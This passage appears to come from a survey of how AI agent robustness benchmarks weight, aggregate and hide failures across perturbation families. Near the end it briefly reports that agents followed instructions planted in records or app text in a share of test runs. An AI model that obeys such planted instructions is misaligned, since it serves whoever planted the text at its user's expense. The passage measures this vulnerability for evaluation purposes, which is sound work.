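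| What counts equally | Qwen3-14B | MUA-RL-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run (published) | 52.9 | 52.7 | 52.4 |
| Every type of perturbation | 51.1 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| Every family | 52.4 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| Runtime errors only | 49.8 | 46.6 | 37.7 |

Qwen3-14B comes first when every run counts equally and last of the three under the other two equal weightings. Qwen3-32B beats it on wording, extra tools and misleading information but scores 12 points lower on runtime errors. If the other three families share the remaining weight equally, Qwen3-14B wins once runtime errors make up more than about 32% of the composite. The published weight is 34%, and weighting the four families equally would lower it to 25%.

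Most of these gaps are too small to show that one model is better. Zhou and colleagues give 95% error margins of about 1.6 points either way for each published composite, and first and third place are only half a point apart. A recalculated average has much the same uncertainty as the original, so the gaps of 1.2 and 1.5 points between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B in the next two rows are also too small. So is the 3-point gap between Qwen3-14B and MUA-RL-32B on runtime errors, where the published margins on each model's drop are about 7 points. The 12-point gap between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on runtime errors is probably real, because their drops from the clean score are 25.0 and 37.7 points, and the two ranges barely overlap even with margins that wide.

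The only clear difference between the two Qwen models lies within one family, and its value to a user depends on what counts as a good response to an error. Zhou and colleagues give credit for repeating a call, which makes sense after a timeout but less so after a message that the login details have expired, when a careful agent might tell the user instead. Much of Qwen3-14B's lead comes from timeouts and messages that the agent has made too many requests. An operator whose software already handles both would have little reason to prefer Qwen3-14B.

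Further down the table, the choice of weights hardly matters. Switching from weighting runs equally to weighting families equally reverses the order of only 6 of the 210 pairs of models. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here it is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1, even though three of the six reversals completely reverse the order of the top three. A high rank correlation indicates that the table as a whole is stable, but someone who plans to buy the top-ranked model should check the top few places directly.

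### Why some rankings survive reweighting

Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested two alternatives to their weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One moved 0.2 of the weight from business to reliability, and the other put all the weight on business. The top four models and the bottom one kept their places both times. The only change in the ranking was that GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability had more weight.

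This stability comes from the results more than from the choice of weights. If one agent scores at least as well as another in every family and better in some, no set of positive weights can rank it lower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest business and reliability scores of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.8 is second on both, and Claude Fable 5 is third on both. In 20 of the 21 pairs of models, the one with the higher business score also has the higher reliability score. The exception is Gemini and GPT, the only pair whose order reweighting can change. Gemini made more money, but GPT was more reliable and moves ahead once reliability counts for a little over half as much as business.

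The comparison between people and models, which the test left out, is more fragile. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also asked people with experience in e-commerce to run the shop, and report that they outscored every model, with 0.708 against 0.700 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The people were more reliable than DeepSeek (0.944 against 0.852) but scored slightly lower on business (0.599 against 0.614), so DeepSeek would lead if only business counted. The published human average also includes two retries after coaching and one reassigned attempt. With only the first completed attempts, it falls to 0.656, below DeepSeek's score.

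Cao and colleagues tested more changes to their scoring, and the ranking moved just as little. They removed each of the nine metrics in turn, gave the computed and graded metrics equal total weight, split the graded metrics into two groups, and replaced the mean with the median. No change reversed the order of more than one of the 78 pairs of models, and the same three models always held the top three places. The reason is similar. Claude Opus 4.6, the winner, has the best score on six of the nine metrics and is close to the best on two others.

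Qwen-3.5-9B got perfect scores on the two metrics that reward short, non-repetitive work, apparently because it made very few tool calls, but it had the worst or nearly the worst score on everything else. It would overtake Claude Opus 4.6 only if those two metrics had about 93% of the total weight. Reasonable weights are therefore unlikely to change the order of these two models.

The choice of grader mattered slightly more than the choice of weights. When Cao and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers, two pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking swapped places. A reweighting test takes the scores as given, so it can't reveal errors in them.

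The results of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė include a ranking that is more sensitive to the weights. Besides the language models, they scored some statistical methods of generating survey answers. One method copies the overall pattern of human answers. Another also uses each person's profile, such as age and job role. With their chosen weights, the first scores 0.936 and the second 0.929. A recalculation with five equal weights gives 0.891 and 0.909, which puts the second ahead. The first method better reproduces the link from attitudes through engagement to job performance, while the second better reproduces differences between demographic groups. Equal weighting raises the weight on group differences from 10% to 20%.

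The stability of a ranking therefore depends on whether the agents have different strengths and on how close their scores are. If the same agents lead in most families, almost any weights give the same order. But a small change in the weights can reverse the order of two agents with similar totals and opposite strengths, such as the two Qwen models. Readers can tell which case applies from the table of family scores, without running a reweighting test.

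### The case for equal weights

With equal weights, anyone can check the arithmetic, and a company can't easily adjust the weights until its own agent scores highest. Equal weights also avoid false precision, because a tester who assigned 23% to timeouts and 31% to rewording would need to explain where those numbers came from.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* treats all weights, including equal ones, as value judgements, whatever method produces them. It says equal weights imply that every component is worth the same and can disguise the lack of a statistical or empirical basis. In AgentRobustBench, equal weights for the four families would mean that a paraphrased request deserves as much attention as a failing tool. That may be right for some users, but it would need to be justified, just as weights of 23% and 31% would.

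Equal weights are also easier to rig than they look, because someone has to decide what counts as one item. Five of the 22 perturbation types in AgentRobustBench are variations on adding a second tool with the same name as the right one. If every type counts equally, duplicate names count five times and timeouts count once. MUA-RL-32B scores highest of the 21 models when extra tools are added. A tester who wanted that model to win could add more of these variations and still claim to weight everything equally. There is no sign that anyone did this.

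Fixing the families, the tests and the weights before seeing any results prevents rigging, whether the weights are equal or unequal. Equal weights for families remain a sensible default for a public leaderboard that serves many kinds of users, provided it also publishes the family scores so that readers can apply their own weights. Equal weights are much harder to defend when a company is choosing an agent for one job, because the company knows something about that job.

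### Weights from frequency and cost

For a particular use, the natural weights follow from how often each disturbance occurs and how much a failure costs. Suppose a share fᵢ of tasks meets disturbance i, the agent solves a share sᵢ of those tasks, and each failure costs cᵢ. The expected cost per task is:

expected cost = f₁(1 − s₁)c₁ + f₂(1 − s₂)c₂ + … + fₙ(1 − sₙ)cₙ

The weight on each family of disturbances is its frequency multiplied by the severity of the failures it causes. A rare disturbance should therefore get a large weight if its failures are severe enough.

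The fictional airline agents A and B, which tie on a plain average, show how this works. Suppose that of every 1,000 disturbed requests, 600 involve rewording, 300 timeouts, 50 renamed fields and 50 misleading descriptions. The expected numbers of failures are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 150 | 60 |
| Timeouts | 72 | 27 |
| Renamed fields | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Misleading descriptions | 14 | 37 |
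| Total | 249.5 | 129.5 |

If all failures are equally harmful, B is much better because it has about half as many. But B has 23 more failures than A from misleading descriptions and 143 fewer from everything else. A becomes the better choice once a failure caused by a misleading description is more than about six times (143 ÷ 23) as harmful as any other failure. That could happen if most failures only lead to a call to a member of staff, while a misleading description leads the agent to cancel a booking that the airline can't restore.

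A simulation can sometimes express these costs in a common unit. The shop in StoreBench pays fines for unshipped orders and ignored returns. These fines reduce its net assets, so the business score already includes a penalty for unreliable service. The separate reliability score counts some of the same failures again. This may be reasonable if late deliveries also damage a shop's reputation in ways the simulation leaves out.

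Figures from real deployments are much harder to find. Zhou and colleagues found a directly matching bug report for 18 of their 22 types of perturbation. A bug report shows that a fault happened at least once, but not how often. Counting reports wouldn't reveal the frequency either, because thousands of users may meet the same fault and file a single report, and faults that software recovers from on its own may never be reported.

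Operators' own logs would be a better source, but companies have little reason to publish records of their failures. Logs also over-represent faults that are easy to detect, such as timeouts, which leave an error message. An agent that acts on a misleading description may leave nothing unusual in the log until a customer complains. Frequencies will also change as suppliers update their tools, and a log from one airline may be of little use for a hospital or a bank.

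The cost of failures is also hard to estimate. The most expensive failures are often the rarest, so even a large operator may have seen only one or two of them. Many costs, such as a lost customer, never appear in the record of the task that caused them.

Rough figures can be enough. The airline choosing between A and B only needs to know whether a wrongly cancelled booking costs more or less than six times as much as an ordinary failure. If misleading descriptions were twice as common, with 50 fewer reworded requests to keep the total the same, that threshold would fall to about three. In either case, an airline would choose A if it put the ratio at 20 and B if it put it at 2.

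## Do different perturbations measure the same thing?

A composite score loses little information if agents rank in the same order in every perturbation family. If the order changes between families, as it does for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, no single number can represent the results.

Agents that solve more tasks under one kind of perturbation usually solve more under others too, largely because they are more capable in general. But the share of its clean score that an agent keeps is much less consistent across perturbations.

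### The case for one dimension

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on any task they have mastered. They tested nine open-weight models on six sets of text questions, ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions. They took 100 questions from each set and asked each one in 24 ways, combining two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings (such as random characters around the question) and two temperatures, which control how random the model's word choice is.

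The study measures robustness by output consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variance in consistency across models and question sets. On film reviews, where every model was right at least 95% of the time, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

They also found that no type of change lowered accuracy much more than the others. For each question set, they tested whether each of the four settings affected accuracy. About 70% of these tests showed no significant effect, and the remaining effects were very small. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that different perturbations are largely equivalent ways of adding noise. If that held for agents, a composite would be more reliable than any of its component scores, because averaging repeated measurements of one quantity reduces random error.

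The evidence for equivalence is weaker than it looks. The largest effect size, 0.005, is a share of the variation in single right-or-wrong answers, and most of that variation comes from some questions being harder than others. On the question set where this effect occurred, it corresponds to a spread of about three percentage points in average accuracy between noise settings.

The tests also compare the average harm from each perturbation, not how the models rank under it. Suppose one model solves 90% of tasks with typos and 50% with padding, while another solves 50% and 90%. The average is 70% under both perturbations, so the tests would show no difference between them, even though the models' ranking reverses.

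The figure of 92.4% has a similar limitation. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on the easiest question set to 45% on the hardest, so the figure largely reflects models answering hard questions less consistently. It is less useful for choosing between two models for the same job. On one set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b had a consistency of 78% and gpt-oss-20b had 56%.

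### From text questions to agents

Even on text questions, the order of models can change with the perturbation. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered 100 grade-school maths problems in six ways that left the answer unchanged. Its scores are accuracies weighted towards heavier alterations. On misspelled and corrupted text, GPT-4o mini scored 85% and the small open model Phi-4-mini scored 47%. When unnecessary material was added, Phi-4-mini led by 78% to 65%. The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came first and second on all six types of alteration, so a composite would represent them well, but not GPT-4o mini or Phi-4-mini.

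*Brittlebench* (2026) likewise reports that changing prompts can alter model rankings because the changes affect some models more than others. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) found that different perturbations produced distinguishable response patterns, but their order was only partly consistent across models.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that their conclusions may not extend to tool use. This caution is reasonable because all their changes affect a single answer to a single prompt, while an agent meets disturbances at several points in a task and has to respond to them differently. After a timeout, it should repeat the call, but when a description is misleading, it should doubt something that looks normal. An agent that does one of these well may not do the other well.

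If robustness came from mastering a task, agents should also keep more of their clean score on easy tasks than on hard ones. But Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between robustness and difficulty across GAIA's three levels. They measured how often agents still succeeded, not whether their answers stayed identical, so their result doesn't directly contradict the result for text. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

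### AgentPerturb: twelve families in two settings

Xu and colleagues built AgentPerturb to separate where a disturbance occurs from what form it takes. It has twelve families of perturbations, each combining one of four targets with one of three types of alteration. The targets are the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the tools' descriptions and formats. The alteration can remove information, add irrelevant information or introduce an error.

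They ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon covers long tasks across many software applications. Perturbations reduced scores by an average of 21.8% of the clean score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon.

Results by perturbation family are available for only five of the models on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, several families did similar amounts of harm, with incorrect procedures doing slightly more than the others. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than anything else. An equal-weight composite would give that family one-twelfth of the weight on both benchmarks. That weighting summarizes the APEX-Agents results reasonably well, but on Toolathlon it would dilute the effect of missing information with eleven smaller effects.

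Xu and colleagues also asked whether different families harm the same tasks. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. After adjusting for clean performance and for differences between models, they found these averages:

| Pairs of families | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same target, different type | 0.45 |
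| Same type, different target | 0.37 |
| Different target and type | 0.39 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that where information is disturbed matters more than how, but the gap is small and the margins of error on both differences reach zero. The most similar pair, at 0.66, was missing context and errors in the user's request, which share neither target nor type. A clearer result is that nearly all the correlations are positive. Some tasks are fragile in general, which partly supports the idea that different kinds of noise are interchangeable.

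These correlations don't show whether a composite ranks agents fairly, because the calculation removes differences between models. The overall results for the ten models are more informative, although they compare settings, not families. The models' percentage losses on the two benchmarks have a rank correlation of only about 0.05. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents, 2.5%, but lost 28.1% on Toolathlon. GLM-5.2 lost less than its predecessor GLM-5.1 on APEX-Agents (27.4% against 40.5%) but much more on Toolathlon (55.6% against 22.1%).

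The perturbed scores agree much better across the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Part of the difference is probably due to chance, since percentage losses are unstable with so few tasks. For example, GLM-5.2's clean score on Toolathlon was 16%, or four tasks out of 25.

### AgentNoiseBench: noisy users and noisy tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two broad families of noise on the same tasks. User noise includes ambiguous or contradictory instructions and changes of topic. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete answers and false information. The table gives average success rates, calculated from the published results for 25 model configurations (some models appear both with and without extended reasoning). τ²-bench is a successor to τ-bench, and VitaBench covers everyday services such as food delivery.

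| | No added noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 33% | 32% |

On τ²-bench, tool noise hurt all 25 configurations more than user noise did. On VitaBench, this was true of only 14. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair a muddled request from general knowledge, whereas a tool's output may be its only evidence about the state of the world. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the gap also depends on how strong the testers made each kind of noise. They tuned the instructions for generating noise to lower a reference model's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

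The two families can differ in average harm and still rank agents similarly. On τ²-bench, success rates under user noise and tool noise correlate at 0.91, so either one predicts the other well. Qwen3-Max with reasoning is a partial exception, since it came first under user noise but tied for fourth under tool noise.

The correlation between the retention ratios is much lower, at 0.23, and it falls to about 0.04 without o3, a model that kept an unusually large share of its clean score under both kinds of noise. More capable agents succeed more often whatever the noise, and dividing by the clean score removes most of that advantage. The resulting ratios show little sign of a general ability to withstand noise.

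Chance may also explain some of this. Most configurations kept between 80% and 95% of their clean score under user noise, and variation between runs could produce a good part of that spread. Random error lowers a correlation even when two tests measure the same thing. The results are therefore good evidence that raw scores move together, but weaker evidence that retention ratios don't.

### Counting the dimensions

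Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure how much separate information a set of scores contains. They start from a table of scores for many models and find its principal components, which are combinations of the scores that don't correlate with one another. Each component accounts for some amount of the variance, λ. The effective dimensionality is:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

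If one component accounts for all the variance, ED is 1. If n components share it equally, ED is n.

Two scores make a simple example. If both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, the components have variances of 1 + r and 1 − r, so:

ED = 2² ÷ [(1 + r)² + (1 − r)²] = 2 ÷ (1 + r²)

ED ranges from 1 for two perfectly correlated scores to 2 for two unrelated ones. For user and tool noise on τ²-bench, the formula gives 1.09 for the success rates and 1.90 for the retention ratios. A composite of the success rates would therefore lose little information, but a composite of the retention ratios would combine two nearly unrelated numbers. Random error tends to raise ED because it looks like extra variety, so Sha and Zhao advise treating the figure as an upper limit.

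Their main example is the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face that averages six capability tests covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. It does not measure robustness. Across 4,576 models, the six scores have an ED of about 1.7. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a correlation of 0.96, so an equal-weight average counts almost the same information twice.

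The names of test categories don't reliably show this kind of overlap. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly, has 20 categories that Sha and Zhao could group into seven. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, for instance, gave much the same results. We can tell only from the agents' scores whether twelve perturbation families similarly contain far fewer than twelve separate kinds of information.

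Even when ED is low, the top-ranked model can change with the weights. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests, the leading model changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. With weights drawn close to equal, the leader still changed 12% of the time. The six scores broadly agree on which of several thousand models are strong, but a few small differences determine which one comes first. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics.

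Sha and Zhao also conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. When they kept only four of the six tests, the ranking's agreement with the full version (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.764 to 0.943, depending on which four. They don't report the same measure for the random weights, so the comparison is loose. Leaving out a test is also the same as giving it a weight of zero. Still, removing a test that measures something distinctive can change a ranking more than modest changes to the weights. Designers of robustness composites should probably spend more effort choosing the perturbation families than fine-tuning their weights.

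Tests that are too easy can make a set of scores look simpler than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software, ED fell by 28% as agents improved. The drop disappeared when Sha and Zhao looked only at tasks whose results still varied about as much as before. Easy tests may have had the same effect in Rabanser and colleagues' results, where fault and environment scores were near the maximum.

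### The most a composite can reflect

The correlation between two scores also limits how closely their average can follow both of them. Let z₁ and z₂ be standardised scores, which means that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let r be their correlation. The composite is c = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ 2. Its covariance with z₁ and its variance turn out to be equal:

covariance(c, z₁) = (1 + r) ÷ 2

variance(c) = (1 + 1 + 2r) ÷ 4 = (1 + r) ÷ 2

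A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of z₁ is 1, so:

correlation(c, z₁) = [(1 + r) ÷ 2] ÷ √[(1 + r) ÷ 2] = √[(1 + r) ÷ 2]

The result is the same for z₂. Unequal weights would bring the composite closer to one score but further from the other, so no positive weights can bring it closer to both than equal weights do.

| Pair of scores | r | ED | Composite's correlation with each |
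|---|---|---|---|
| BBH and MMLU-Pro | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| User and tool noise, success rates | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| User and tool noise, retention ratios | 0.23 | 1.90 | 0.78 |
| Two unrelated scores | 0 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics and MuSR, selected models | −0.64 | 1.42 | 0.42 |

The last row comes from a subset of 188 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Among these, models that did well in mathematics tended to do badly on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. The average of the two scores is therefore a poor guide to either. But across all 4,576 models, the two scores have a correlation of about +0.5, which would raise the limit to 0.87. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. A composite that works well for comparing models of all kinds can therefore work badly for choosing among a shortlist of similar ones.

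A low ED is not enough to justify a composite, as the last row also shows. The ED in that row is lower than that of two unrelated scores, yet the composite represents its parts less well. If two tests ranked agents in exactly opposite orders, ED would be 1, but every agent would have the same average. Testers therefore need to check that the correlations are positive as well as strong.

The limit falls as the number of families grows. For n equally weighted scores that all have the same correlation r with one another, the composite's correlation with each is √[(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n]. For twelve families, this is 0.29 if the scores are uncorrelated and 0.95 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9.

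### One agent can still be an exception

Effective dimensionality (ED) and correlations describe a population of agents, and one agent's unusual failure barely changes them. Suppose 100 agents each score the same in all four families of the airline example, with a mean of 74 and a standard deviation of 10. ED is exactly 1, and a buyer who knows an agent's score in one family knows its score in the other three. If one agent that scored 90 in every family instead scores 26 with misleading descriptions, ED rises to about 1.16. With 1,000 agents, it rises to about 1.02. Someone who saw those figures would conclude that a single score was enough, which would be badly wrong for that agent.

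In AgentRobustBench, for example, the model trained only on worked examples almost always failed after a runtime error. No one could have predicted this from the results of the other 20 models.

A strong correlation between perturbation families has been observed only among the agents already tested. It is a reasonable guide to a new agent built in much the same way, but a less reliable one if the training method, tools or surrounding software differ. A buyer considering an agent with such differences should test it on each important family, even if earlier agents ranked the same way on all of them.

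## How an average hides a severe but narrow failure

An agent can fail nearly every task in one perturbation family and still get a respectable composite score. This is masking: a large failure in one family leaves the composite almost unchanged. How far the composite moves depends on the family's weight. Suppose a family has weight w, and an agent's score in it falls from r to zero while its other scores stay the same. The family used to contribute w × r to the composite and now contributes nothing, so:

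fall in composite = w × r

With n equally weighted families, each has weight w = 1/n. If the score on one family falls from 80% to zero, the composite drops by 20 points with four families, 6.7 points with 12, and 3.6 points with 22. A test with more families catches more kinds of failure, but each failure lowers the composite less.

A reader can also work backwards from a composite C to the worst family result it allows. The extreme case is an agent that is perfect everywhere except in one family, where it scores x. Then C = (1 − w) + wx, which gives:

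x = 1 − (1 − C) ÷ w

A composite score of 90% over four equally weighted families means that each family scored at least 60%. With ten or more equally weighted families, the composite can be 90% even if one family scored zero.

Strong current agents have such uneven profiles. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) added four hazards, one at a time, to 618 tasks in nine simulated apps. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of tasks with no hazard. It passed 96.2% when an attempt to save a change returned an error that left it unclear whether the change had gone through, and 93.7% when a record contained planted instructions. But it passed only 53.2% when some text contained a request for a change in an app outside the task, and 45.6% when someone other than the user, such as a friend, asked for the task itself to be changed.

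The mean of these four scores is 72%, low enough to make a buyer ask questions. If the test had included eight more families on which the same agent scored 96%, the mean would have been 88%.

### LIBERO-MOR: seven robot models and 22 perturbations

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) published enough detail to trace how averaging masks failures at every level. They tested seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The 40 simulated tasks include putting a bowl on a plate and turning on a stove.

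LIBERO-MOR groups its 22 perturbations into five domains by where they enter. Ten affect vision, such as blur or a partly covered camera. Four affect the written instruction, three the robot's readings of its own position, three its movement commands and two the physical scene. Each perturbation has three severities. With 40 tasks and five random starting points, each model has 13,200 perturbed runs. Each also has 200 clean runs, which brings the total for all seven models to 93,800.

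The composite is the success rate over all perturbed runs. Each of the 22 perturbations has the same number of runs, so each has a weight of 1/22, or 4.5%. Ten are vision perturbations, which together make up 45% of the weight, while physical scene perturbations make up 9%.

This composite does distinguish between models with the same clean score. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeed in 95% of clean runs, but under perturbation GR00T-N1.7 succeeds in 57% and AVA-VLA in 50%. Across the seven models, overall retention ratios range from 50.2% to 64.6%.

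OpenVLA-OFT has an overall retention ratio of 52.6%. It keeps between 64% and 67% of its clean success when the instruction is reworded, vague or full of typos. When the testers leave the instruction intact but add one to three distracting clauses, it keeps only 0.4%, with two successes in 600 runs. Five of the other models keep at least 60% of their clean success under the same change, so the task is still possible.

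Now suppose a developer repaired this failure completely, so that OpenVLA-OFT kept 65% of its clean success with distracting clauses too. Its overall retention would rise by:

(65 − 0.4) ÷ 22 = 2.9 points

The new figure would be 55.5%, and OpenVLA-OFT would still rank fifth of the seven. The leaderboard would barely change even if the model went from almost never following a cluttered instruction to following it as well as any other altered instruction.

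### Breakdowns that are too coarse

Splitting the composite into five domains doesn't reveal the problem either. OpenVLA-OFT's retention ratio for language is 49.1%, the mean of 64.3%, 64.7%, 66.8% and 0.4%. Retention is even lower (45.1%) when the robot's readings of its own position are disturbed, so a developer who relied on the domain scores would probably work on that problem first and leave the distracting clauses for later.

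The table shows retention ratios, in per cent, for three of the models, from the composite score down to a single severity level. Some of these ratios are recalculated from the published success rates.

| | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 perturbations | 64.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Language (4 types) | 68.8 | 49.1 | 58.2 |
| Distracting clauses | 71.6 | 0.4 | 65.4 |
| Vision (10 types) | 58.0 | 51.5 | 39.5 |
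| Motion blur, all severities | 34.4 | 30.5 | 2.3 |
| Motion blur, strongest severity | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA have similar composites, but OpenVLA-OFT fails with distracting clauses and UniVLA fails with motion blur. UniVLA's domain scores partly reveal this, since vision is clearly its weakest domain. But the robot manages almost nothing under motion blur, and a vision score of 39.5% makes it look as if it manages two-fifths of its usual work with a poor image.

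Averaging over severities hides another difference. OpenVLA-OFT keeps 60.5% of its clean success under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium and 2.2% under strong, while UniVLA fails even under mild blur. A slow-moving robot might produce only mild blur, in which case it could use OpenVLA-OFT but not UniVLA. π0.5 has the best composite score of the seven models, but it succeeded in only one of 200 runs with strong motion blur. TBD-VLA, which came second overall, kept about 68% of its clean success at every severity of blur and would be the safer choice for a fast-moving robot.

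The weights multiply at each level of averaging, so one severity of one perturbation has a weight of 1/22 × 1/3, or 1/66. If OpenVLA-OFT handled strong blur as well as mild blur, its composite would rise by only 0.9 points. Giving the five domains equal weight would make failures on individual vision perturbations even harder to see, because each vision perturbation would have a weight of 1/5 × 1/10, or 2%, less than half its current weight.

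Tests of tool-calling agents show the same spread across severities. The seven models that Zheng and colleagues tested solved 98% of clean tasks, 87% under the mildest perturbations, 72% under medium ones and 49% under heavy ones. The mean of the three perturbed scores is 69.5%, close to the medium score but 20 points above the heavy one.

Even a single cell of the table can combine runs in which the agent encountered the perturbation with runs in which it didn't. In the runs with all four hazards, Lia and Roy Dipta found that agents read the planted instructions only 56% of the time. Agents followed those instructions in 10% of all runs, but in about 20% of the runs in which they had read them. The lower figure therefore understates by about half how often agents follow planted instructions they have read. Better agents also tended to encounter more of the hazards, so an agent can look safe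 because it didn't explore far enough to encounter them.

### Masking after a software update

Developers also watch averages over time to check that a change to an agent hasn't broken anything. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied how well this works for an agent that takes food and drink orders. They wrote 238 checks, grouped by the component of the agent they test, such as the part that splits an order into steps. None of the checks calls a language model, so the results are the same every time, and 225 of them run in 2.4 seconds.

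The agent initially passed all 238 checks. Zhang and colleagues then disabled one component at a time and compared the overall pass rate with the pass rate for that component's group of checks.

| Disabled component | Checks in its group | Group's fall (points) | Overall fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting off-topic requests | 11 | 36 | 1.7 |
| Detecting the customer's intent | 20 | 25 | 4.2 |
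| Escalating difficult requests | 16 | 50 | 4.6 |
| Scanning for harmful input | 19 | 63 | 5.0 |
| Rewriting the request | 15 | 80 | 5.9 |
| Splitting an order into steps | 11 | 91 | 5.9 |
| Matching words to catalogue items | 21 | 95 | 26.5 |

The row for harmful input follows the masking formula exactly. Its group has 19 of the 238 checks, or 8%, so a 63-point fall in the group lowers the overall rate by 5 points. In some other rows the overall rate fell by more than the formula gives, because the fault also broke checks in other groups. This effect is largest in the last row, where the overall rate fell by 26.5 points because nine groups depend on matching words to catalogue items. An aggregate therefore detects widespread faults reasonably well but is poor at detecting those confined to one group.

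In a second trial, Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate set of 16 checks for another business, Starbucks in Singapore, and disabled the same seven components. The overall pass rate fell by between 6 and 38 points. Part of the difference from the first trial arises because the set is smaller, so each group of checks makes up a larger share of it.

These results are less surprising than they look in the table. Each group of checks tests one component, so it is bound to fail when that component is disabled, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also argue that a small overall fall could pass for random variation. This is true of tests that run the full agent. If an agent succeeds in about 90% of 238 live runs, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so a real fall of 1.7 points would be easy to dismiss as chance. It isn't true of their own test, because the checks give identical results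 every time and any score below 100% means something has changed.

The study also describes a fault that reached customers. After the developers tightened a rule against placing orders without the customer's confirmation, the agent failed to place about half of the orders that customers had confirmed. The overall score, assigned by a language model that graded the conversations, barely moved, and only a full human review found the problem. The score missed the fault because the grader didn't detect the failures, not because an average hid them. A failure in half of all confirmations isn't narrow, and an accurate grader would have detected it. Zhang and colleagues present this as a case for component-level checks, but a breakdown based on the same grades would also have missed the fault.

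The component checks would also have missed it, because the relevant group was one of four that contained no checks. Zhang and colleagues report such groups as "uncovered" instead of giving them 100%, so developers at least know where to look. An untested component has zero weight in the composite, so even a severe failure there doesn't change the score. The researchers also recreated two older faults from the agent's history, and neither changed any group's result. The study is good evidence that small groups of checks locate the faults they were written for, but it doesn't show that they locate unexpected ones.

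### When the average is the right number

Defenders of the mean can reply that a narrow failure should have a small effect on the score. If disturbances appear in a test as often as they do in use, the average success rate is the best single estimate of how often the agent will succeed. A failure that affects 1% of tasks then lowers the average by at most one percentage point, and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes falls by the same amount.

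Software engineers have worked this way for decades. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the calculation. An operational profile gives the probability P(x) that a user will make each possible request x. If F(x) is 1 when the system fails on that request and 0 when it succeeds, then:

probability of failure = sum over all requests of P(x) × F(x)

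Zhao uses an older study of nine large IBM software products to show the danger of ignoring how often failures occur. About a third of the faults belonged to a class that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A developer who fixed every failure listed in a detailed breakdown could therefore spend months on problems that customers would almost never encounter.

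The reply is correct if the mix of tests matches actual use, but most robustness tests aren't designed to match it. Chen and colleagues say that their equal weights describe a specified mixture of tests, and that an operator with frequent communication delays may care about a different profile. Zhao similarly distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. Deliberately difficult cases are good at exposing weaknesses, but their average score doesn't estimate how often a user will see a failure.

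Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tried to use a more realistic mix of faults. They collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from public projects that connect tools to agents, and injected faults in the proportions they found. Explicit error messages made up 71.2% of the faults, wrong or malformed results with no error message 19.1%, and delays or missing replies 9.7%. Average task quality fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. They warn that the proportions describe reported incidents, not failure rates in operation. The same limit applies to the bug reports behind AgentRobustBench.

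An operator who knows how often each class occurs in use can correct existing test results without rerunning the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to reweight the results by comparing each class's share of the tests with its expected share in use.

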